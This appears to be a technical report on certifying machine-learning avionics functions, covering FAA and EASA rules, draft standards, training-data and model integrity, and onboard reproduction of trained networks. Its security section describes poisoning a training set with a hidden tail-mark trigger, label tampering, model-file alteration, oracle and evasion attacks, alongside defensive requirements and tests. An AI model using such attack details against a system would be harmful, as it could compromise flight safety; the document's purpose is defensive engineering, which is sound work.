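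In the United States, the FAA still sets cybersecurity requirements case by case. Since the Boeing 787, it has issued special conditions, which are rules for a single design, whenever a new or modified airliner has connections that the general regulations do not cover. It issued 68 for cybersecurity between 2013 and 2022. These conditions generally require the applicant to keep out unauthorised users, prevent harmful changes to systems needed for safe flight, and establish procedures that maintain the protection in service.

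The FAA's 2024 proposal would turn these conditions into a general rule, also numbered 25.1319, with matching rules for engines and propellers. It was still a proposal when GAO reported in July 2026. *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) describes special conditions that the FAA published in June 2026 for a Honeywell modification to the Boeing 757-200 that could allow access from outside networks. A notice from the US Department of Transportation sets similar conditions for Honeywell's changes to the Falcon 900EX, to address access from inside the aeroplane. An applicant who adds a connected camera system to an existing airliner should expect similar conditions.

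None of these rules is specific to machine learning, but EASA applies AMC 20-42 to learned functions, with adaptations. Separate European regulations, known as Part-IS, require approved organisations to manage threats to their own computers. The regulation for design and production organisations has applied since October 2025. It matters more for a learned function than for most equipment, because an attacker can change the function's behaviour while it is being trained.

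### Training data and labels

The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) argues that the existing standards may help secure the software on the aircraft but do not protect the training data or the computers used for training. The sample requirements below are for the traffic camera and use invented figures.

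In a poisoning attack, an attacker alters the training data to change what the model learns. Suppose 100 of 100,000 training images show an aircraft with an unusual mark on its tail but are labeled as empty sky. The network could learn to ignore aircraft with that mark and still detect all the others. It would then pass its tests, because no test image contains the mark.

> The recorder shall sign the images and measurements from each flight, together with a list of the files, before anyone copies them. The training program shall reject any flight whose files do not match the signature.

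A digital signature is a code calculated from the data with a secret key. If anyone changes the data afterwards, the code no longer matches. The signed list is needed because signatures on separate files would not reveal a missing file. Testers can verify the requirement by altering one pixel, swapping two files and deleting another, and checking that the program rejects the flight each time.

Signatures do not help if the data was already poisoned when the developer acquired it. EASA mentions a technique for detecting this, called STRIP, which blends an input image with several others and compares the network's outputs. Blending normally changes the output, but if the input image contains an attacker's hidden mark, the output tends to stay the same. Testers therefore need an image that contains the mark to see the effect, and they do not know what the mark looks like.

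An attacker could also change the labels instead of the images. Checking 600 labels at random works well against careless errors, which are scattered through the data. But if an attacker relabelled 50 gliders as empty sky in a set of 100,000 images, the check would have only about a 26 per cent chance of including any of them.

> Two separate teams shall label each image without seeing each other's labels. Nobody shall be able to change an approved label without both teams' agreement.

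Testers can plant 300 wrong labels in one team's work. If the comparison catches all 300, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about 1 per cent of such errors. They should also try to change an approved label using only one account.

### Outside models, tools and training computers

Developers often start with a network that another organisation has trained on general images, because they then need fewer images of their own subject. Such a network could contain a hidden response that survives further training. The software libraries used for training usually come from outside too. The Aerospace Industries Association lists DO-330, aviation's standard for qualifying software tools, among the standards that are not enough for complete protection.

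> The developer shall use outside models, libraries and tools only if they are on an approved list that gives the supplier, version and digital fingerprint of each. The developer shall start training from random weights unless it starts from an outside model whose training data it knows.

Reviewers can calculate the fingerprints of the files on the training computer and compare them with the list. A match confirms that the team used the approved files, but not that the files are harmless. Starting from random weights removes one source of doubt but requires the team to collect more data.

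An intruder on the training computer could change the settings or the loss function, or replace the finished weights.

> A separate team shall repeat the training on an isolated computer, using the signed data and approved code, and shall obtain exactly the same weights.

This requirement is also the test. Meeting it takes some effort, because computers that add many numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. Comparing the two networks' answers on test images would be easier but could miss a hidden response, since both networks would answer ordinary images correctly. Repeating the training does not reveal a corrupted library if both computers use it.

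### The model file

Mechanics load new software from laptops and airport networks, and the FAA lists both as possible sources of attack. A model file is an attractive target because an attacker could alter a few weights without changing the file's size or format, and no reviewer would notice the change by reading the weights.

> At each start-up, the processor shall check the signature and version of the model file. If either is wrong, it shall disable the function and alert the crew.

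For verification, testers can change a single bit of the model, interrupt loading halfway, and try to install an earlier approved version. The earlier version has a genuine signature, so without a version check an attacker could reinstall a model with a known weakness.

An attacker may also want to copy the model, because anyone with a copy can search for inputs that mislead it without access to an aircraft. EASA warns of a slower method, the oracle attack, in which an attacker sends the model carefully chosen inputs and learns about it from the outputs. Encrypting the model file makes copying harder, but attackers could still obtain equipment when airlines sell, repair or scrap it, so engineers should not rely on secrecy to keep the function safe.

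### Sensor inputs

EASA uses the term evasion for attacks that make small changes to the input in order to cause a large change in the output, like the pattern of 128 pixels. A requirement against them has to limit the worst case:

> For each test image, no combination of brightness changes of up to 1 per cent per pixel shall move the reported bearing by more than 0.5 degrees.

Testers can look for violations with a program that repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whichever direction increases the error. If the program finds nothing, a better search might still find a violation. A verification tool such as Marabou can prove whether violations exist for a network as small as the runway one, but it may not be able to handle full-size images. Even a proof covers only tiny changes to the images in the test set.

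A proof about tiny changes would not cover a misleading pattern painted on the ground, and it is unclear which assessment should. The safety assessment considers natural conditions, and the scope of DO-356, as listed by the standards seller GlobalSpec, excludes physical attacks. Painting the ground beside a runway is deliberate but not electronic, so the safety and security teams could each reasonably leave it to the other. EASA's description of evasion is not restricted to electronic access, which suggests that the security team should handle it. The applicant should settle this with the authority early.

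Some functions depend on radio signals that an attacker could imitate. GAO's September 2026 report *Aviation Cybersecurity* found that the FAA had not completed its assessments of spoofing (sending false signals) and jamming. If an attacker spoofed an aircraft that did not exist, a collision-avoidance network that matched its advice table perfectly would still give the table's advice about it. Engineers therefore need a requirement on the input, such as comparing each reported position with the direction the signal came from. They can verify it by transmitting false reports in a shielded laboratory.

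### When rejecting an input is also dangerous

EASA wants learned functions to be capable of "failing safely and securely" when they meet a new kind of attack. On a runway, these two aims can conflict. To keep out altered images, a security engineer would make the input filters reject anything suspicious. But losing the data from all three subsystems is itself catastrophic, and an attacker could cause that loss without deceiving the networks, by making the images look strange enough for the filters to reject. The Aerospace Industries Association describes a related threat, model bypassing, in which an attacker creates conditions that stop the system from using its model.

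To resolve the conflict, engineers have to change the design so that rejecting the images no longer means losing the steering. They cannot compare probabilities, because they have none for the attack, and they cannot choose the less serious outcome, because wrong steering and lost steering are equally serious.

A backup source of position can keep the aircraft steered when all three filters reject their images, but its requirements depend on why the images were rejected. If natural conditions cause the rejection in one landing in a million, the backup can be allowed to fail in one of every 1,000 such landings, and the aircraft will lose its steering in only one landing in a billion. An attacker can cause the rejection at will, so the one-in-a-million rate no longer applies, and the backup must be one that the attacker cannot interfere with.

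Satellite navigation is a poor choice, because an attacker who can interfere with the cameras might also jam the satellite signals. Inertial sensors measure the aircraft's movement without an outside signal. They drift, but the aircraft needs them only briefly. An aircraft that touches down at 60 metres per second and slows by 3 metres per second every second stops in 20 seconds. In that time, an error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the sideways acceleration adds up to a position error of 2 metres.

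The filter can also be stricter in the air than on the ground, because before touchdown the aircraft can still abandon the landing and climb away (a go-around).

> Before touchdown, if two or more subsystems reject their images as suspicious, the flight management system shall begin a go-around. After touchdown, if fewer than two subsystems provide valid positions, the flight management system shall steer by the inertial sensors, starting from the last position on which two subsystems agreed.

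Testers can verify this in a simulator by feeding in suspicious images at different moments, including the second before touchdown. They should also check that the last agreed position was not itself the result of an attack, for example by comparing it with the satellite position recorded at the time.

This derived requirement must go back to the safety engineers, who may well object that an attacker could force repeated go-arounds until the aircraft ran short of fuel. The engineers might limit the number of landing attempts or require the second attempt to be at a different airport.

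### Guidance for learned functions

In its February 2024 paper, the Aerospace Industries Association urged the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee to cover security in the first issue of its machine-learning standard. It warned that otherwise applicants might be unable to show that their systems were secure, and authorities could not approve them. It also proposed assurance levels for security aspects unique to machine learning, so that developers would put the most effort into the greatest risks.

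The committee kept security out of the first issue. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, it approved a separate subgroup for information security, SG9, in July 2025. The subgroup planned to start by analysing the gaps in existing guidance, and it aims eventually to produce guidance for developers. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists the subgroup's report, an assessment of information security concerns, as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The title suggests that the report will describe the problems before anyone sets objectives for solving them. Those objectives could take a long time to arrive, since the general standard is still a draft more than five years after the Statement of Concerns.

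EASA moved sooner, setting three security objectives in the second issue of its Concept Paper, which came out a month after the association's paper. The applicant identifies the security risks that could affect safety, including evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks (IS-01), documents how to reduce them (IS-02), and shows that the measures work (IS-03). These objectives follow the same order as the conventional security process, but they do not specify how much poisoned data a check must detect or how large a change to an image the function must withstand. Applicants have to propose those figures and persuade the authority to accept them.

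## Carrying the requirements into the onboard code

Engineers train a model and measure its accuracy on powerful computers on the ground. The onboard version usually runs on a slower processor, is built with a different compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) and sometimes uses a different number format. The test results apply to the aircraft only if the onboard software behaves like the model the engineers tested.

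Engineers judge the model against the requirements until they freeze it after training. The frozen model then becomes the specification for the onboard software, which programmers write to reproduce it.

### The W-shaped lifecycle

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down one side from requirements to code and up the other through tests at each level. In 2020, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean joined two Vs into a W for machine learning. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in the W.

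In the first V, engineers design and verify the model:

1. Write the requirements for the ML constituent.
2. Collect, label and prepare the data.
3. Choose the kinds of model to try, the measures of success and the training computers.
4. Train candidate models and pick one.
5. Test it on the held-back test set and pass its failures to the safety assessment.

In the second V, they implement it:

6. Turn the model into software for the aircraft's processor.
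7. Check running time, memory use and accuracy on that processor.
8. Confirm that the team used the right data correctly throughout.
9. Test the system against its requirements.

"Correct" means something different in each V. A model can pass the first V even if it is wrong on 5 per cent of images, but the software passes the second only if it reproduces the model. SAE International and EUROCAE likewise treat a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct or incorrect. If the traffic camera's trained model gives a wrong bearing for some image, the onboard software should give the same wrong bearing, and even a more accurate answer would mean there was a programming error.

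### What the model description must contain

In the draft standard, a document called the ML model description connects the two Vs. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) explain in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* that the description omits anything that matters only for training, such as the loss function. It must include everything a programmer needs to reproduce the model's outputs.

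Most of the examples below come from a network that estimates a helicopter's take-off weight, which helicopters have no onboard sensor to measure. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes the network, which uses 14 flight parameters sampled 25 times at half-second intervals.

| Content | Example | Possible error without it |
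|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Scale speeds of 0–90 metres per second to 0–1 | A programmer scales from 0–100, so 45 becomes 0.45 instead of 0.5 |
| Architecture | The formula for each layer and the connections between layers | The programmer uses another formula with the same name |
| Weights | Every value, with the dimensions of each array | The right numbers end up in the wrong places |
| Starting state | Clear the network's memory before each estimate | An estimate depends on the previous take-off |
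| Number formats | 32-bit floating point, with a rule for values that are too large | In 8-bit integers, which stop at 127, 127 + 1 has no defined result |
| Order of operations | The sequence of additions | Rounding changes the output |
| Permitted difference | None | Testers cannot decide whether the software passes |

Valot and colleagues keep the scaling in separate data-processing requirements, but the programmer needs both documents.

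The 2025 paper sorts these details into four levels. SL0 gives the mathematical formulas. SL1 adds number formats and what happens when a value exceeds its range. SL2 adds the order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials. SL3 adds the processor's rounding rules and special instructions. Software that matches the trained model at SL3 gives the same outputs as the model.

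Engineers often export a model in ONNX, a common exchange format. Valot and colleagues found that ONNX omits critical details of some formulas and does not define what happens when a value exceeds its range. In *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk, Jenn presents a working group that is developing a stricter version for safety-related systems. Critical Software, a member of the group, is using mathematical methods to remove ambiguities. In their 2026 paper, Valot and colleagues object that few machine-learning engineers use the stricter format, and that rigidly specifying each algorithm would stop programmers from using a processor's faster instructions.

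### How rounding changes an output

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a processor keeps three significant figures and a neuron has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and −100. The exact sum is 0.8.

- From left to right, 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding 0.4 again still gives 100, and subtracting 100 leaves 0.
- Starting with the small numbers, 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101, and subtracting 100 leaves 1.

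Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers keep about seven significant figures, so rounding errors are usually tiny. But a compiler that rearranges additions for speed can still change the last digits of a result.

Some processors also have an instruction called fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third, rounding only once. For example, 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088, which rounds to 5.61 at three significant figures. Subtracting 5.60 then leaves 0.01. The fused instruction subtracts before it rounds and gives 0.0088. This result is more accurate, but it does not match that of a model that rounds after each operation.

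### Exact and approximate reproduction

Semantics preservation means keeping a model's meaning when translating it into onboard software. Valot and colleagues define it through the accuracy requirements. If the trained model meets all the required accuracy limits when run on the test data, the software built from its description must meet them too.

The simplest approach is exact reproduction, in which the onboard code gives the same outputs as the trained model, down to the last bit. The model's accuracy results then apply to the code without further argument. In 2026, Valot and colleagues tested nine combinations of processor, compiler, number format and settings. Eight reproduced the trained model exactly on the test data. The ninth did not, because its compiler had used fused multiply-add, and a stricter compiler setting removed the difference. The test set had 2,110 samples, so by the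 rule of three we can be 95 per cent confident, for each of the eight combinations, that fewer than about 1 in 700 similar inputs would give a different output.

For approximate reproduction, engineers allow each output to differ by up to ε. They must then hold the trained model to a stricter limit, to leave room for the difference:

error of trained model ≤ R − g

R is the limit in the requirement, and g is the most that differences of up to ε could add to the error. For the average absolute error, g equals ε. An earlier weight estimator in the 2025 paper had an average error of 0.053 and a limit of 0.07, which left 0.017 for ε. The tightest limit on ε came from R², the share of the variation in weight that the model explains. The model scored 0.841 against a minimum of 0.83, and Valot and colleagues calculated that ε could be at most 0.008.

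They then compared several versions with the trained model on 4,288 samples.

| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an avionics processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

The limit of 0.008 is too high because its formula uses the model's bias, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model's output is 0.1 too high on one sample and 0.1 too low on another, so its bias is zero. If rounding moves each output another 0.01 away from the truth, the mean squared error rises by 0.0021, which is 21 times what the formula allows. Using the average absolute error instead of the bias would give a limit of about 0.003 for the weight estimator. The 32-bit version would still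 pass easily, but the 16-bit floating-point version would be borderline.

A tolerance for the traffic camera could read as follows, with invented figures:

> For every test image and for 1 million simulated images, the onboard software shall report the same aircraft as the trained model, with bearings that differ by at most 0.01 degrees.

The trained model must then be within 0.99 degrees in at least 95 per cent of images, so that the onboard software is within 1 degree in the same images. The words "the same aircraft" matter because the software discards low-scoring boxes. With a cut-off of 0.5, an aircraft disappears from the output if rounding changes its score from 0.5001 to 0.4999.

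This comparison needs no labels because the trained model supplies the reference output for any input, so testers can use a million images. Valot and colleagues used the test set for simplicity, but they doubt that it is enough to check an implementation.

### Runway signs at level D

In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) tried to fit a trained model into the existing software standards. They borrowed an idea from model-based development, in which engineers design a function as an executable diagram and write code directly from it. A trained network can take the diagram's place because it consists of simple arithmetic. The network then serves as the low-level requirements, and the written requirements behind it serve as both system and high-level requirements. Level D has no objectives for low-level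 requirements, so nobody has to trace the weights.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, applied this approach to a camera system that finds airport signs. Among other requirements, the network had to detect signs 10 to 30 pixels high, in clear visibility, within 100 milliseconds and with a precision above 95 per cent. They defined precision as the share of signs that the network found, which machine-learning engineers usually call recall.

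They also counted the training data as part of the high-level requirements, whereas Banks and Ashmore compare it to low-level ones. At level D, no objective would cover the data if it were a low-level requirement, but because they treated it as high-level, it had to pass a review for accuracy, consistency and compliance with the written requirements.

The data consisted of 500 images from a flight simulator and about 50 frames from videos filmed in cockpits. The network found more than 99 per cent of the signs in the test images. Dmitriev and colleagues examined 11 development and verification objectives and concluded that a level D project could meet them all. Their own study left out three: software architecture, loading the program onto the target computer, and compatibility with that computer. They ran the network only on a PC. They had no aircraft project, so there was no formal safety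 assessment to which they could send derived requirements.

The 99 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it appears. When the network failed on test images, the team investigated the failures, improved the data and retrained the network until it passed, so the test set was no longer independent. The team also shuffled the simulator images before dividing them into training and test sets, so both sets could contain images of the same sign.

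### A second network for level C

At level C, a single network cannot meet the objectives on traceability and coverage. *Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, adds a second network and a monitor to address this. Under an established principle, two sufficiently different components developed to level D can together support a level C function.

The networks had different designs, programming languages and developers, and the team trained them on images from different simulators. The monitor forwards the first network's result only if both networks detect the same type of sign and their bounding boxes overlap enough. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid.

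The team examined 23 further objectives. It met 14 directly and covered four about executable code by testing the networks on a PC. It used the architecture to justify the other five, including those on tracing low-level requirements and on structural coverage. The second network gives the authority a reason to accept the first even though engineers still cannot trace it, provided that the two networks make different errors and the monitor detects the disagreement.

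The monitor uses a rather loose threshold. It accepts two boxes if the area they share is at least 32 per cent of the area they cover together. Two boxes 40 pixels wide can therefore be offset sideways by 20 pixels and still count as agreeing. In the level D design, the next step crops the image to the first network's box and reads the text, so the system could read only half of a sign. The team chose the threshold to keep the output available more than 95 per cent of the time, not to meet a safety objective. Both networks were also trained on simulated images of some of the same airports, so both might miss a real sign that is dirtier than any in the simulators.

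### From a PC to avionics processors

Later work has filled some of the gaps left by these early demonstrations. The 2026 helicopter study assumed level C and ran a single network on two avionics processors. Valot and colleagues treat the requirements for the ML constituent as the software's high-level requirements. One of these requirements limits the average error to 3 per cent of the maximum take-off weight, or 150 kilograms for a 5-tonne helicopter. The network's average error was 1.9 per cent.

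Another requirement is that no calculation inside the network may exceed its permitted range. To prove this, the team calculated the highest and lowest values that each layer could produce. The original design contained functions with no upper limit, so the team replaced them, along with some slow exponentials, with a simple function that limits values to between 0 and 1. This changed the network, because one of the old functions gave 0.5 for an input of zero and the new one gives 0. Valot and colleagues note that such a change may reduce accuracy, in which case engineers have to train the network further.

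Valot and colleagues also disagree with Dmitriev and colleagues about where to put the weights. They store the weights as a parameter data item, a separate file that changes what the software does without changing the program, so engineers can install a retrained model without writing new code. Dmitriev and colleagues rejected this option in 2021 because DO-178C requires applicants to verify all behaviour that results from the file, which they considered impossible for a large network. Valot and colleagues limit the overall size of the weights and require the program to work reliably with any weights within that limit. This protects the program from a file that would cause an overflow, but it does not show that the new weights give good estimates, so it only partly answers the objection.

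### What engineers can still trace

Nobody can trace a single weight to a requirement, but engineers can trace the data, tests and versions around it. An invented record for the traffic camera could contain these links:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Bearing within 1 degree in at least 95 per cent of images |
| Data requirement | At least 100 encounters for each combination of conditions |
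| Dataset | Version 12, with its digital fingerprint |
| Training run | Code version, settings and random starting values |
| Model | Version 7, trained on dataset version 12 |
| Onboard software | Build 31, containing model version 7 |
| Test result | 95.8 per cent, from build 31 on test set version 5 |

If engineers discover that a clock was wrong on three flights, they can find every model trained on data from those flights and every test result that used it. If an aircraft in service gives wrong bearings in haze, they can trace its software build back to the images of haze in the training data.

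Dmitriev and colleagues built part of such a chain. At level D, they sorted test images into folders named after the requirements. At level C, they tagged each image with the data requirements it met, and their tool, DataTrace, produced a table of the links. Ordinary version-control systems handle large numbers of images badly, so the team kept the images on a server and stored only references to them with the code. DATE's 2026 conference abstract *Performance first, trust later?* describes Aidge, a set of tools that extends traceability from the trained model to the onboard software.

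Reviewers can use the links to find gaps between requirements. In the runway-sign studies, the system requirement covers signs up to 75 metres away, but the data requirements cover only distances of 10 to 16 metres. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots travels 16 metres in about a second. The team chose 75 metres arbitrarily, but in a real project a reviewer who followed the link from the distance requirement would find no data requirement for most of the range.

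The links also help engineers decide what to repeat after a change. If they change the anti-skid threshold from 15 to 14 per cent, they can find the few tests that depend on it. Retraining can change every weight, so they have to repeat all the accuracy tests, even if they added only images of haze. They can keep the code reviews and the proof against overflow if the program is unchanged and the new weights stay within the limits.

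## What standards groups, regulators and manufacturers propose

Requirements, test results and traceable records help an applicant only if an authority accepts them as evidence. EASA and the FAA are deciding what to accept in different ways. Bezzecchi and colleagues call EASA's approach top-down, because EASA writes general objectives first and then applies them to projects. They call the FAA's approach bottom-up, because the FAA settles the evidence for one project at a time and plans to generalise later. SAE and EUROCAE are drafting a standard that both authorities could accept, as they accept DO-178C for conventional software.

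### The draft standard

SAE numbers the draft ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers it ED-324. The draft adds a layer between the existing standard for aircraft systems and those for software and hardware, without replacing any of them. The table goes through the processes that Bezzecchi and colleagues list, with invented examples for the traffic camera.

| Process | What the applicant writes down | Example |
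|---|---|---|
| System and safety | The severity of each failure and the system requirements that the ML constituent must meet | A wrong bearing is a major failure, so the constituent is at level C |
| Requirements and architecture | The constituent's functional requirements and its logical parts | Report the bearing to within 1 degree in at least 95 per cent of images |
| Data management | Quality criteria, methods of collection and preparation, and the division into three sets | At least 100 encounters for each combination of conditions |
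| Model design | How engineers built, trained and tuned the model | The network's layout, loss function and training settings |
| Validation | Reasons to believe that the requirements and architecture are correct and complete | Trials in which pilots find the other aircraft from a bearing that is 1 degree out |
| Verification | Evidence that the data, the processing descriptions and the trained model meet their requirements | Results from flights that the developers kept out of training |
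| Implementation | The usual software and hardware evidence, plus a comparison with the trained model | Onboard bearings within 0.01 degrees of the trained model's |

Engineers can make the comparison in the last row only after putting the parts together. Suppose one software item sends each pixel's colours in the order red, green, blue, and the item that runs the network reads them as blue, green, red. Each item could pass its own tests, but the combination would not reproduce the trained model.

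According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue of the standard covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. Applicants must still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment assigns the function a level above C. These limits exclude GE's runway system, which is at level A, and Boeing's collision-avoidance network, which was trained by reinforcement learning. The first issue also leaves out human factors and information security, which now has its own subgroup. The committee has not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B.

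### From 1,800 comments to a December deadline

SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. Comments can range from spelling corrections to objections in principle, so the total doesn't measure how much members disagreed. EUROCAE opened the seventh draft to public comment that August. At the time, SAE and EUROCAE planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June.

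The committee missed the June date. In early December 2026, EUROCAE still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The group next meets on 7 December, 24 days before the target. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so the first applicants may have to interpret the objectives without examples. The committee is also preparing a report on reinforcement learning for the same date.

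If the standard is published, each authority will still have to accept it separately before it becomes a means of compliance. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a processor design for neural networks, expects the standard to be recognised under EASA's future rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has set three conditions: the standard must apply to air traffic systems as well as aircraft, cover the whole development of a constituent, and reflect practice across a wide range of companies. EASA was also worried that the standard would arrive too late for its rulemaking.

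### EASA's objectives

Applicants proposed using neural networks in certification projects before EASA had any rules for them. In April 2022, the agency responded by issuing a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), under its rules for small aeroplanes. The condition requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in the first issue of the Concept Paper. EASA said it issued the condition because the existing rules did not adequately cover explainability or the ethical assessment of a system.

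The second issue of the Concept Paper, from 2024, is also not definitive guidance. EASA can apply it to a project through a certification review item, which records how the agency and the applicant will handle a special question. EASA therefore works project by project, as the FAA does, and "top-down" overstates the contrast between them. The main difference is that all European projects start from the same list.

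The list includes the objectives on data and security, and several on the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues and Stefani and colleagues describe these:

- Define performance measures and check the model against them on independent data (LM-02 and LM-05).
- Identify the computers and software libraries used for training, and qualify them if the safety case relies on them (LM-03).
- Give quantifiable limits on the generalisation gap (LM-04).
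- Document each change made in converting the trained model for the aircraft, and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour (LM-06).
- Show that the data and the verification cover the whole ODD (DM-08 and LM-16).

The last item is the hardest to satisfy. EASA wants evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps, and suggests checking the model's stability and the amount of data in each small region, such as each of the traffic camera's 1,024 combinations of conditions. In August 2026, Stefani and colleagues found that nobody had published a comprehensive process that meets EASA's demands for both completeness and representativeness. Werner and colleagues complain that EASA gives little guidance on an earlier step, turning assumptions about the whole system into an ODD for the model.

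EASA also expects requirements on explanation, which conventional software seldom needs. Developers and certifiers must be able to investigate why the model produced an output, and pilots need enough information to decide whether to rely on it. If nobody can fully explain the model, the applicant has to add other safety measures. For the traffic camera, an explanation requirement could read (with an invented figure):

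> When glare prevents detection in part of the camera's view, the display shall mark the affected directions within 0.5 seconds.

Under this requirement, the pilot learns where to look out of the window but gets no explanation of the network's weights. EASA also wants the system to record data for monitoring and accident investigation.

Like the draft standard, EASA's initial policy excludes levels A and B. An applicant cannot claim a lower level just because the model is a small part of a larger system.

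### The proposed European rules

NPA 2025-07, from November 2025, contains EASA's first proposed rules for AI and responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to the rulemaking plan, EASA based the work on the second issue of the Concept Paper, so applicants who have followed that paper should find much of the proposal familiar.

EASA told Halldale, for its article *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposal would require organisations to define the operational domain of each AI system and show that the training, validation and test data represent it. They would also need traceable data, independent datasets, quality controls and, where necessary, labels. After approval, they would have to monitor measurable performance indicators and detect deviations. Models would not be allowed to learn in operation, and any retrained version would have to go through a controlled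 change process.

The monitoring requirement deals with a weakness in any failure probability measured before approval, which is that conditions can change afterwards. An invented requirement for the traffic camera could be:

> Each month, the operator shall compare the camera's reports with the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast. If the share of missed aircraft in any ODD condition exceeds the approved limit, the operator shall stop using the function in that condition.

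This comparison would miss aircraft that do not broadcast their positions, such as some gliders, so the operator would need another check for them, such as pilots' reports.

EASA's first proposal is general and does not adapt the rules for each part of aviation. A second proposal is meant to do that, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that EASA would issue it in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet published its responses or issued the second proposal. A separate consultation on the third issue of the Concept Paper ended in August. For now, an avionics maker has to plan around the second issue of the Concept Paper and agree the details with EASA.

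In a paper for other aviation authorities, EASA suggests first asking what task the system supports, what decisions it may influence, what the limits of its domain are, and what nobody should use it for. On the last question, if a traffic camera reports bearings but not distance, the applicant could state that pilots must not use it to judge separation.

### The FAA's roadmap and issue papers

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for frozen models. Whether the software is learned or hand-written, the applicant must show that the equipment performs its intended function and that its failures have acceptably small effects. But the agency lacks an accepted way to show this for a learned function. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA treats the trained model as the lower-level requirements, which nobody can trace to the higher-level ones. The agency suggests making up for the missing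 traceability with extensive stress tests of the item, followed by further tests of the system and the aircraft.

The roadmap also tells designers to treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a person. A requirement such as "The system shall act as a second pilot" leaves unclear who is responsible for what. The designer has to list the crew's duties and the system's duties separately, and is accountable for whether the system performs its duties.

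For each early project, the FAA and the applicant settle the details in an issue paper, which records a new certification question and the agreed way to resolve it. The agency plans to publish a certification position paper on a kind of use once several issue papers have dealt with it. The roadmap scheduled the first position paper for early 2026 and gave no date for the advisory circulars that would follow. The FAA also supports research into alternatives such as the Overarching Properties, which Paul and colleagues applied to the runway system.

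Issue papers let the FAA fit its demands to an actual design, but a company with a different design cannot be sure what the agency will ask for until it starts its own project. The FAA acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to bringing products to market.

The FAA is also cautious about using a backup system to contain a model's errors. It asks why a backup that can guarantee safe performance is not the primary system. One possible reason is that the backup works only for a short time. In the runway system, inertial sensors can take over briefly, but they drift too much to replace the cameras for long. The requirement for a backup should therefore specify how long it must work, and the applicant should explain why the backup could not do the whole job.

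### The Collins cruise-level function

The best-documented American project is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, the small network that replaces a computationally intensive calculation of the best altitudes for a flight. Collins chose it because it only advises the pilot and is at level D. Evans quotes Kyle Ford of Collins as saying that the function "wasn't a new capability" and that the aim was to test the route to certification.

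Bezzecchi and colleagues describe what Collins submitted in a white paper:

- the network's design and intended use, including its ODD
- the datasets, how Collins collected and selected them, and how it trained the network, including the tools and settings
- test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for an advisory function

Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year to agree on a method of compliance, which they recorded in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. The method applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. The FAA did not relax its demands even though the network was only one component of a larger program.

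An accuracy requirement for such a function could read as follows, with invented inputs and figures:

> For every combination of weight, wind and temperature in the ODD, flying at the recommended level shall use at most 0.5 per cent more fuel than flying at the level chosen by the original algorithm.

A limit on wasted fuel is better here than a limit on altitude error. When two neighbouring levels are almost equally efficient, it hardly matters which one the network picks. At another weight, the same altitude error could waste a lot of fuel or result in a level higher than the aircraft can reach.

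The published accounts come largely from Collins's own staff, since Ford works there, as does one of Bezzecchi's co-authors. They show that the FAA will agree on a method of compliance for a neural network, but give little evidence about harder cases, such as a traffic camera at level C. The Collins case has three advantages that the camera does not. The original algorithm can supply a reference answer for any input, the pilot can ignore bad advice, and level D does not call for the low-level requirements that a network lacks.

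The FAA plans to study three common uses of AI: solving equations efficiently, recognising features in an image, and perceiving an aircraft's surroundings. The Collins function belongs to the first group. The FAA would need similar projects in the other two before it could extend its findings to functions that use cameras.

### How manufacturers would limit the problem

Manufacturers generally propose using machine learning only for functions that conventional software performs badly. According to Evans, Jean-Guillaume Durand told a panel that Joby uses machine learning for only three functions in its autonomous flying system: navigation without satellite signals, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Conventional software does the rest, so the company needs data requirements only for those three functions.

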